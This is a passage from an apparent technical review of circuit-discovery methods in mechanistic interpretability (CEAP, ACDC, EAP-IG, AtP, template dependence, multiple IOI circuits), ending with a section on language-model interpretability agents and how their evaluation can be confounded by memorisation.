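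Here $a^k$ is the activation after step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient of the metric at that point. Suppose an activation moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three steps, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The long middle step has no effect on the output, so the total effect is 2/3, and CEAP gives that value. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. It would therefore rank this edge above one with a true effect of 1. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP avoids such mistakes when the edges' effects add up, which isn't always true in a real network.

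To test CEAP on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models (a family of language models in many sizes, trained on public text), the researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found a circuit on each. CEAP's four circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, and were about as faithful. The researchers analysed each template separately, so the improvement applies to new prompts that use the same template.

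### The same task in a different template

Wu and colleagues took 1,000 agreement prompts in different templates, found a circuit for each prompt and compared every pair of circuits. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups.

Circuits also varied with the template on IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M. Most of the Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small formed a continuum instead of separate groups. The IOI circuits in that model fell short of the researchers' faithfulness target even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the total, so the differences between them are harder to interpret.

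Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can try every template. They also warn that intervening on a circuit to change a model's behaviour may not work on templates the researcher hasn't tested.

However, the agreement templates differ in more than wording. In "The book next to the tables", the verb agrees with the first noun, so the model has to carry that noun's number forward to the end of the prompt. In "The teachers the parent", the verb agrees with the last word, so the number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. The same grammatical rule applies to both prompts, but only the first requires a transformer to move number information between positions, and that alone could produce different circuits.

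In Wu and colleagues' tests on models for Python code, circuits for different templates overlapped no more in a sparse model than in an ordinary one. Training had set most of the sparse model's weights to zero, a method that makes circuits smaller, and the ordinary model was the one closest to it in overall performance. On the first task, closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one. On the second, continuing correctly after "else" or "elif", it was 0.39 in both. These circuits contained about 5% of the edges, so the overlap was well above the 0.03 expected by chance.

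Among the sparse models, overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell. Overlap between the two unrelated tasks rose too, so the models may just have been reusing the same few components for everything.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on templates without using patching. They ran the model once per prompt and traced which earlier components caused each attention head to attend where it did. The circuits for individual IOI prompts formed clear clusters. In GPT-2, the clusters depended on the order of the names, so "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" led to different circuits even when John was the giver in both. In Pythia-160M, the clusters depended more on small changes in wording.

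The heads often stayed the same across clusters but received different signals. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the models again reused components, but many signals were specific to one language. A list of heads can therefore hold across prompts even if the explanation of what signals they receive doesn't.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, looked at whether such differences go along with differences in performance. He divides a task into subtasks and scores every edge on each of them. A model is circuit-stable if the scores remain similar from one subtask to another, for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers:

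$$\inf_{S \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\,[K(c_s, c_{s'})] > \varepsilon$$

Here, $\mathcal{P}$ is the collection of divisions, *s* and *s′* are subtasks from the same division *S*, $c_s$ is the set of edge scores on *s*, and *K* is the rank correlation between two sets of scores.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 subtasks for numbers of one to eight digits. Grouping subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five families, including one for sums in which the first number was longer and another for sums in which the second was longer. Order shouldn't matter in addition, but reversing the two lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The number of families depends heavily on the cut-off. All the subtasks form a single family at 0.4, and nearly every subtask is its own family when the cut-off is close to 1.

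### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits with different edges work differently. In its main task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and then has to predict the target word. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC, which goes through the edges one at a time and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted three circuits for each model and condition, 75 in total.

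Circuits from different word-frequency bands differed, with an average Jaccard index of 0.366 in the largest model. But separate extractions from the same band reached only 0.385, so most of the difference was not due to word frequency.

The researchers then ran each circuit on prompts from the other bands. The largest model's circuits scored 88% on their own band and an average of 86% on the others. No model lost more than about three percentage points. In all models above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

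Transfer was less even than these averages suggest. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer words. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. The smaller circuits may be part of the same mechanism but lack some edges needed for rarer words.

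The researchers also ran a patching test, replacing the residual stream at the last token with the one from a prompt in another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output matched the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time. But this figure is for the layer where patching worked best, which was near the end of the network (layer 23 of 24 in one model). The residual stream may already contain the answer by that layer, so the result is weak evidence of how the model computed it.

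The method might also have been unable to detect separate mechanisms at all. As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Using ablation, they confirmed in six of the ten models that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP layers.

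In those six models, circuits for the same rule had an average index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. With two candidate answers to choose between, circuits were nearly 100% accurate on their own rule and 58% accurate on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models that learned two clearly different ones.

The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, again varying word frequency within a fixed sentence frame. Circuits lost at most two percentage points on average when moved to another frequency band. Unlike in the main tests, circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and in four of the five models the uneven transfer went in the opposite direction.

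### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Whether a circuit appears to work on other prompts also depends on which connections the test leaves intact. Suppose a head sends its output to two later heads, and only one of those connections is in the circuit. An edge-level test patches the other connection, while a source-level test leaves both intact because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

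*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares edge-level and source-level accuracy for the strict core, which is the set of edges found in all five conditions. In the largest model, the core had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. These figures are only for the strict core, and the full circuits performed well at edge level.

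A source-level score can still support a claim about which components matter, but it can't show that the selected connections are enough, because the test also keeps connections that were rejected in the search. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit has the same limitation, since their circuit is a list of heads and they kept each head's full output.

### Do templates trigger different mechanisms?

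Wu and colleagues changed the sentence frame, while the frequency experiment kept the frame and changed the words. A model could use the same mechanism for rare and common words but separate mechanisms for different sentence structures.

But Wu and colleagues' evidence is mainly about overlap, and the frequency experiment shows that overlap alone is unreliable. Showing that two templates use different mechanisms would require running the circuit from one template on prompts from the other, which Wu and colleagues didn't do systematically. They report one pair of prompts, chosen as an example, whose circuits had an index of 0.13. The measure is the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones.

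| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The second prompt's circuit works fairly well on the first prompt. When the first prompt's circuit is used on the second prompt, the model favours the wrong verb form, which Wu and colleagues describe as the circuit pushing the output the wrong way. That may overstate the result. The counterfactual for the second prompt is "The teachers the parents", which calls for the opposite verb form, so the measure should already be negative on the counterfactual. They don't report that value, but if it was around −0.22, the first prompt's circuit had no effect.

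Franco and colleagues didn't run a transfer test either, but the size of the drop in overlap gives some indication of whether the mechanisms are separate. Overlap was only slightly lower between frequency bands than within them. For the agreement templates, it fell from substantial within the two groups to almost zero between them, which looks much more like the positive control with its two separate rules. This makes separate mechanisms more likely for those templates than for the frequency bands, though it isn't proof, because the experiments used different search methods and models.

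There is more evidence that circuits carry over for IOI. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for small circuits that reproduce GPT-2 small's answer to a single IOI prompt. Circuits found on the prompt itself often reproduced the answer poorly, while circuits found on other, randomly chosen IOI prompts sometimes reproduced it well. In one example with circuits of 500 edges, 66 edges appeared in every circuit, including one based on the average over 1,000 prompts, so circuits found on separate prompts can evidently have a common core. However, Wu and Barez didn't sort these results by template.

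The IOI circuit also works on some prompts where, by Wang and colleagues' account, it should fail. They describe it as suppressing the name that repeats. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests it on prompts in which both names repeat, because an extra sentence mentions Mary again before John gives the drink. The mechanism they describe gives the circuit no way to choose between the two names, but it still performed well. The same heads were still useful, for reasons the account doesn't explain.

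### Failures on single prompts

A circuit can also fail on individual prompts from the templates it came from. Miller and colleagues had noticed that faithfulness varies widely between prompts even when the average is good. Wu and colleagues argue that the most extreme scores are mostly harmless, because they come from dividing by a very small number. They measure unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_C}{Q_M}\,\right|$$

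where $Q_M$ and $Q_C$ are how much the metric changes between the counterfactual and the clean prompt in the full model and in the circuit. If the full model changes by 0.50 and the circuit by 0.40, unfaithfulness is 0.2. If the changes are 0.01 and 0.05, it is 4, although the circuit is closer to the model in absolute terms.

A circuit's unfaithfulness score can also get worse as the circuit grows. For one agreement prompt, it was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 with more. Prompts with high unfaithfulness usually had a small change in the full model, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

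Wu and colleagues explain why circuits of a fixed size capture less of the behaviour on prompts where the model responds weakly. When the model responds more strongly, most of the increase comes from the important edges, while the many minor edges contribute about as much as before. The minor edges therefore make up a larger share of a weak response, and the circuit leaves most of them out. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing, so that prompts with almost no effect don't dominate the score.

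*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched the original tasks' inputs for cases where a circuit's output is far from the model's. The IOI circuit and a circuit for completing Python documentation both did much worse on their worst inputs than on average. The IOI circuit did badly in romantic contexts, for instance. Other failures had no pattern that the researchers could recognise, so it isn't clear that adding a few missing heads would fix them.

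### A circuit for each prompt

Wu and Barez explain one prompt at a time, using what they call a query circuit, instead of looking for a single circuit for the whole task. Their method generates nine paraphrases of a question, finds a circuit on each of the ten versions, and keeps the one that best reproduces the model's behaviour on the original. They score a circuit by how far its behaviour is from the full model's, relative to how much the model's behaviour differs between the original and counterfactual prompts. The score is 1 for an exact match and 0 if the error is at least as large as that difference.

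The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's connections, had an average score of 0.6. An ordinary EAP-IG search on the question alone required about 200,000 edges to reach the same score. Some of the improvement may come from having ten attempts, since the method picks the best one by the same score that the researchers report.

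The better circuits were also more useful for changing the model in a test on 32 prompts for which GPT-2 small showed strong gender bias. Removing gender-related features found in the best of ten circuits reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for features from the worst.

A query circuit can show which connections were enough to produce one particular answer, but not whether the model would use them again if someone reworded the question or asked a different one. To find out, a researcher would have to run the circuit on other prompts, or compare many query circuits and look for connections that recur.

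## How is a subgraph chosen, and how much of the choice can be automated?

Patching only gives each component or edge a score. A researcher still has to decide which scores are large enough to count, which inputs to trace further back, and when the circuit is finished. The first circuit researchers made all these decisions by hand. Algorithms now do much of the searching, but a person chooses their settings, and different settings can produce very different subgraphs from the same prompts.

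### Tracing the IOI circuit by hand

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from GPT-2 small's output. In each round, they used path patching to find the heads that directly influenced what they had already found, with the ABC prompts (three unrelated names) as the counterfactual. Then they looked at where those heads attended.

| Round | Paths they patched | What stood out | What they had to decide |
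|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From every head at the last token to the logits | Three name movers, which raise the logit difference, and two negative name movers, which lower it | To search among heads only, and how large an effect to follow up |
| 2 | From every head to the name movers' queries | Four S-inhibition heads | To search the queries and not the keys or values |
| 3 | From heads at the second "John" to the S-inhibition heads' values | Four heads, which attend either to the first "John" or to the word after it | To concentrate on the values, and to split the heads into two groups |
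| 4 | From earlier heads to the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John" | Two previous-token heads | Whether to trace any further |
| 5 | From every head to the logits again, after removing all the name movers | Heads that now do the copying | How many of them to include |

The search in round 2 covered only the name movers' queries. Their values seemed to be copies of the input words, and the keys at "Mary" probably contain little about the task because the word comes so early in the sentence. This argument is plausible, but the search would have missed any head that acts mainly through the name movers' keys or values.

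In round 3, four heads had a significant effect, but the two groups in the finished circuit contain seven. In round 5, the researchers took the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them backup name movers, though only four closely resemble name movers. Of the other four, two copy both names about equally, one favors the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

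### The same work on a larger model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried this kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads (64 in each of 80 layers), compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. The researchers studied how the model produces the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

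The first round still took little compute because the logits are a sum, so the researchers could calculate every component's direct contribution from a single run per prompt. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers patched in the activations of all 45 from a question with a different right answer, the model mostly gave that question's answer letter.

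The researchers also had to make several judgements here. They measured each contribution relative to the average over A, B, C and D, which leaves out components that only establish that the answer should be a letter. They sorted the heads into four groups by attention pattern, but warned that the groups have no sharp boundaries. They had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

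They then traced mainly one of the four groups further back, to heads that bring in information from the correct answer's text. They did not find the rest of the circuit. They called the manual work "very labor intensive" and asked for more automation.

### ACDC: removing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided the usual workflow into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric. They decide which units to treat as components. Then they patch repeatedly to remove everything unnecessary. The ACDC algorithm automates the last step:

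1. Begin with the whole model, and go through its components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, take the incoming edges one at a time and replace what the edge carries with its value on the counterfactual prompt.
3. If this barely changes the output, leave the edge patched permanently. Otherwise restore it.

"Barely" means that the KL divergence from the full model's output rises by less than a threshold τ:

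$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here *G* is the full model, *H* is the current subgraph, and *H*<sub>new</sub> is the subgraph without the edge. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.05 and the divergence is 0.20. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.23, the edge is dropped. If removing the next one would raise it to 0.30, that edge is kept. The threshold limits the increase in divergence from each removal but not the total, so a hundred removals that each add 0.03 would raise the divergence by 3.

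ACDC needs about one forward pass over the prompts for each edge, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. With 50 IOI prompts, one search took eight minutes on a single A100 GPU, but searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so a model with ten times as many components needs about a hundred times as many passes.

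On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On IOI, it kept nine heads, all from Wang and colleagues' 26, but neither of the negative name movers. With a threshold about fourteen times lower, it kept 443 edges, which included the negative name movers but also many heads that aren't in the manual circuit. When Conmy and colleagues had the algorithm maximise the logit difference instead, it didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold, because removing them improves the score.

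ACDC can also miss redundant components. In a one-layer model built so that either of two heads is enough to produce the output, ACDC removes whichever head it tests first, because the other still works, and then has to keep the second. The resulting circuit is faithful but contains only one of the two heads.

### Estimating the scores from gradients

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) replaced the separate patching runs with edge attribution patching (EAP), the gradient estimate that Haklay and colleagues later made position-aware. EAP assumes the metric changes linearly as an edge's activation moves from its clean value to its counterfactual value, so the slope at the clean value predicts the result of patching. One backward pass gives the slopes for all edges, so scoring them all on a pair of prompts takes two forward passes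 and one backward pass. The researcher then keeps the *k* edges with the largest absolute scores.

On two of three tasks, EAP matched the manual circuits better than ACDC did, despite inaccurate estimates. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in real patching scores and were typically about twice as large. Syed and colleagues therefore recommend using EAP to discard most edges and ACDC to search the rest.

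The straight-line assumption fails worst where the slope is close to zero at the clean value but the metric changes further along. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addresses this with EAP-IG, which averages the slopes over several blends of the two prompts' token embeddings. The paper uses five blends, so EAP-IG still takes little compute. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence as the metric. EAP doesn't, because the divergence from the clean output has a slope of exactly zero on the clean prompt.

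They compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the selected heads had no incoming edges, so the clean input never reached them. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, because little else works without that edge. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks.

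Circuits built from EAP and EAP-IG scores weren't always as faithful as those built from real patching scores. On IOI, with logit difference as the metric, the EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while the circuits from real patching soon exceeded 0.8. Even real patching scores are an imperfect basis for a circuit, because they measure each edge's effect with all the other edges intact.

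### Two ways to miss an important component

Researchers can check a high score by patching the component, but they rarely check low scores. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, therefore looked for components that matter but have low gradient-based scores, and found two common causes of this mismatch.

The first is saturated attention. When the weight that a head gives to a word is close to 1, it barely changes with the underlying score. If the word's score, relative to the rest, is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the counterfactual prompt, the weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12. But the slope at 8 is only about 0.0003, so the straight-line estimate is a fall of 0.003. To correct this, the researchers recompute the attention weights with the counterfactual query or key, and use gradients only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than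 two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. If a component raises the metric by 2 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later components, its total effect is 0.2. An estimate of −2 for the indirect part would be only 11% off, but the estimated total would be zero. GradDrop addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer responsible for the −2 reveals the direct effect. The method takes one extra backward pass per layer. In one test on Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from the attention correction.

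Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to decide what to patch first. A researcher patches components in order of estimated effect, then patches random groups of the remaining components to bound the size of any effect the estimates missed. Patching everything would be infeasible because Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### How the methods compare

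Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark measures the faithfulness of each method's circuits at a range of sizes, so a method's score doesn't depend on one convenient choice of cut-off. In the 2025 results, mask-learning methods and attribution methods such as EAP-IG did best. A mask-learning method gives each edge an adjustable switch and trains all the switches together to preserve the behaviour with as few edges as possible. Entrants in that year's BlackboxNLP shared task improved on the earlier results, partly by combining several methods.

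*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies EAP-IG to four models to find how they predict whether a sentence should continue with a living or a non-living noun. The circuit for Qwen 3 4B contained 1.74% of the edges, and those for the other three models contained 7% to 13%. Repeating the search with three samples of prompts gave circuits that overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.8 or more.

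### What people still have to choose

These percentages depend on human decisions. The animacy study compared several metrics and settled on the average logit across about 400 to 450 living nouns minus the average across a similar number of non-living nouns. It kept only prompt pairs that the model separated by a margin of more than 0.5, chose which circuit sizes to try, and took the smallest that reached 85% faithfulness. A target of 95% would have given larger circuits.

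Besides the task and its prompts, researchers have to choose at least the following.

- **The units.** In the model that completes Python documentation, one attention head does two different jobs at different token positions. Conmy and colleagues treated each head as a single unit across all positions, so ACDC couldn't separate the two.
- **The metric.** Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separates the manual circuit's edges from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On IOI, it scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with logit difference. On Greater-Than, the scores were 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with the task's own metric.
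- **The replacement value.** With zeros instead of counterfactual activations, the IOI score fell from 0.87 to 0.54. But on two tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, zeros gave a perfect 1.0 on both, while counterfactual activations gave 0.68 and 0.20.
- **The threshold or circuit size.** A threshold has no fixed meaning across ablation types. At the same threshold on IOI, ACDC kept an average of 353 edges with counterfactual activations and 2,195 with zeros, according to Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.

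The same decisions affect the test of a finished circuit. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for published circuits are sensitive to small changes in the ablation: the replacement value, whether the ablation covers whole components or single edges, and whether it treats token positions separately. A score therefore depends on the test as well as the circuit. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit difference in their own test. Conmy and colleagues' edge-level version kept 3.24 out of 4.11, or 79%, although they also used different prompts.

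Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues proposed stricter, statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has any unnecessary parts. They tested six published circuits. Those that researchers had built into a model passed, while those found in trained models met the criteria only to varying degrees.

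### Several subgraphs for the same prompts

Even if everyone agreed on the settings, more than one subgraph might satisfy them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues looked for every explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. They found that several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations that fitted equally well.

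Chen and colleagues looked for the same thing in trained language models, mainly GPT-2. They used mask learning and set every edge outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda_o}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here *R* is the set of edges already found, |*E*| is the number of edges in the model, $\sigma(l_e)$ is how far the switch for edge *e* is turned on, and $\lambda_o$ is the penalty's weight. The other terms in the training objective reward circuits that perform the task, have few edges, and leave the rest of the model unable to perform it.

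On IOI, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks and task variants, the index for a pair of circuits was between 5% and 11%.

The researchers also repeated the IOI search many times with several methods.

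| Method and what varied between runs | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask learning with zeros, random starts | 987 | 20 | 6,560 |
| The same, with the overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |
| ACDC with zeros, order of heads | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| ACDC with counterfactual activations, order of heads | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| Mask learning with counterfactual activations, scored on the task, random starts | 320 | 35 | 644 |
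| The same, scored by KL divergence | 499 | 226 | 787 |

How much circuits from different runs agree depends on how much they have to reproduce. Nearly half of an average circuit's edges appeared in every run when the circuit had to match the model's whole output distribution, but about a tenth did when it only had to favour the right name over the wrong one. If activations are replaced with zeros rather than counterfactual activations, a circuit also has to supply everything the two prompts have in common, and there seem to be many ways to do that.

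Chen and colleagues explain the variety mathematically. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, a circuit's output is the sum of those amounts. A model with 32,000 edges has so many subsets of edges that some will have almost the same sum despite sharing few edges. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, small differences between those sums don't change the answer. This argument shows that such subgraphs exist, but not that the model uses each one as a separate mechanism.

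They go further and describe the circuits as alternative mechanisms that are all active in normal operation, but their own results make this doubtful. If the two IOI circuits worked independently, removing the first should leave the second nearly intact, since they share only 96 edges. But without the first circuit's edges, the model's accuracy was 46%, about chance. Either the few shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit only works when the rest of the model is switched off.

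### A circuit with three edges

The twenty circuits from the search with the overlap penalty had only 11 edges in common, but those edges alone did the IOI task with over 90% accuracy. Twenty random sets of edges, each the same size as these circuits, would have no edge in common. From the 11 edges, Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit of only three that reached 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output.

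That head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. In the intact model, it attends mostly to "Mary" and so works against the right answer. It probably helps in the three-edge circuit because the circuit supplies only its values. With no input to its queries and keys, the head can't pick out a name and probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head suppresses "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. If this is correct, the circuit does solve the task, but by a method that the model doesn't normally use.

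Chen and colleagues also tested whether the three edges are necessary. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy above 99%, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. In a single chain, removing one edge would already block the route, so the edges must also matter in combination with other parts of the model. When they banned all three edges from the search, they couldn't find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy for the whole task. They could when they treated prompts that begin "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" as separate tasks, so whether the three edges are necessary depends on what counts as one task.

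### Does a circuit have to be the only one?

One reply is that a circuit only has to be good enough for its purpose. Chen and colleagues regard the circuits they found as meaningful, and object only to calling any of them *the* mechanism. For someone who wants to know whether a small part of GPT-2 can do IOI, either of the two circuits is enough.

Someone who wants to remove a behaviour can't stop at one sufficient circuit and has to find every route that can produce the behaviour, including the second head in ACDC's redundancy example. Hanna and colleagues expect that many circuits can be faithful to a task, but that one which is also complete should be "relatively unique". They couldn't confirm this for their own circuits because testing completeness takes a lot of computation and it isn't clear which ablations to use.

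Explaining how the model normally produces its answer also requires checking that the circuit's parts behave the same way in an ordinary run. Researchers who used ACDC to find a circuit for how GPT-2 small chooses "he" or "she" then ran the model without patching and confirmed that the heads attended to the words the circuit required. For the three-edge IOI circuit, the same check would compare where head 7 in layer 10 attends in the circuit and in the intact model.

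## Can AI agents take over the work of explaining what the parts do?

A circuit search produces a list of heads, MLP layers and edges. Someone then has to work out what each component does and which ones do the same job, as Wang and colleagues did when they sorted the IOI heads into name movers, S-inhibition heads and other groups. This means looking at where a head attends and what it writes, guessing its role, and designing prompts and patches that could show the guess is wrong. In 2026, several groups tried giving this work to language models.

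### An agent that writes its own prompt pairs

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model. The agent receives 20 prompts and one component of a circuit that people have already found. It can list token positions, look at attention patterns, run activation patching, and apply the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into token probabilities, skipping any later layers. In each round it analyses the latest results, states several hypotheses and requests new experiments, often on prompts it writes itself. Its instructions require it to run patching before it reaches a conclusion. Once every component has a description, the same model groups the components at each token position without further experiments.

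In one run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a name mover in the IOI circuit. In the first results, the head put more than 0.8 of its attention on the recipient's name. The agent proposed five explanations, ranging from a rule about acts of giving to a tendency to attend to names early in the sentence. It then tried other verbs, swapped the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head finds the person who isn't acting and predicts that person's name.

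This is a fair description of what the head does on these prompts, but it leaves out the S-inhibition heads, which steer the head's attention in Wang and colleagues' account. The agent studies each component separately and has no tool for path patching, so it had little chance of finding this effect.

### Agreement with published explanations

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits that researchers had already explained. The last column of the table gives the share of components that belong to the largest published group. A system that gave every component that group's description would get this score without doing any research.

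| Task | Model | Components | Published groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Completing acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Recalling an object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Tracking which box holds what | Llama-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

They measured agreement in three ways:

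- Component functionality accuracy: GPT-5 reads the agent's description of a component and picks the published group description that fits best. The score is the share of correct picks.
- Cluster functionality accuracy: GPT-5 does the same with the description of each group the agent formed. The score is the share of a group's members that belong to the published group it picked, averaged over groups.
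- Component assignment accuracy: This ignores the wording. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones in the best possible way and counts the components that end up in matching groups.

The agent analysed every component three times and made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per analysis. It scored fairly high on all three measures but rarely matched the published explanations completely. A much simpler one-shot baseline did about as well. In it, the same model received a fixed set of results for ten prompts, with randomly drawn counterfactuals for the patching, and wrote its description in a single pass.

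Either the agent's own experiments added little, or the scores don't measure what they added. Haklay and colleagues favour the second explanation. The agent tested whether its hypotheses held on new kinds of prompt, which the baseline couldn't do, but the scores are based only on final answers. The results don't show which explanation is right, and there are also reasons to distrust the published answers as a standard.

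### Labels that fit only some of the time

Earlier researchers had called head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. It may do so more regularly on IOI prompts, where the label came from, but the label is misleading as a description of the head's general behavior.

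The box-tracking circuit has a bigger problem, because a published label describes some of its heads well and others hardly at all. The circuit's prompts list objects in boxes and end with, for example, "Box F contains the". The published account labels 40 heads as value fetchers, which attend to the right object and copy it to the output. On 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most to the right object at least half of the time, and one did so in 2% of cases. For five heads, the logit lens ranked a wrong object first more often than not. An agent would lose points for correctly describing a head that the label doesn't fit.

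### Remembering and guessing

Claude could also have memorised some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the groups, their roles and most of the head numbers, with a few errors. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the circuit. The agent's ordinary output gave no sign of memorisation. It never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still contained mistakes.

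Claude didn't recognise the box-tracking circuit, but it sketched an algorithm close to the published one from a single example prompt. There are only so many plausible ways to look up an object in a list, so an agent could guess the right one and score as well as if it had found it by experiment.

To see how much the systems relied on evidence, the researchers corrupted the results of the IOI experiments. They mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself, and raised the copy's share α from 0 to 1:

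$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Accuracy hardly changed at first and fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the scores. The flat stretch below 0.7 is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the recipient. With α at 0.7, 0.24 stays on the recipient and 0.56 moves to a random word. But if the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, the 0.56 lands on different words while the 0.24 is always on the recipient, so a careful reader could still find the pattern. Claude may have done that, or it may have relied on what it remembered.

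### Swapping heads that are supposed to do the same job

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same function, each should be able to stand in for the other. They exchange the two heads' query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, and measure how far the model's output distribution moves. Separately, they exchange the value and output weights, which determine what it writes. The distance between two heads is the average of the two effects:

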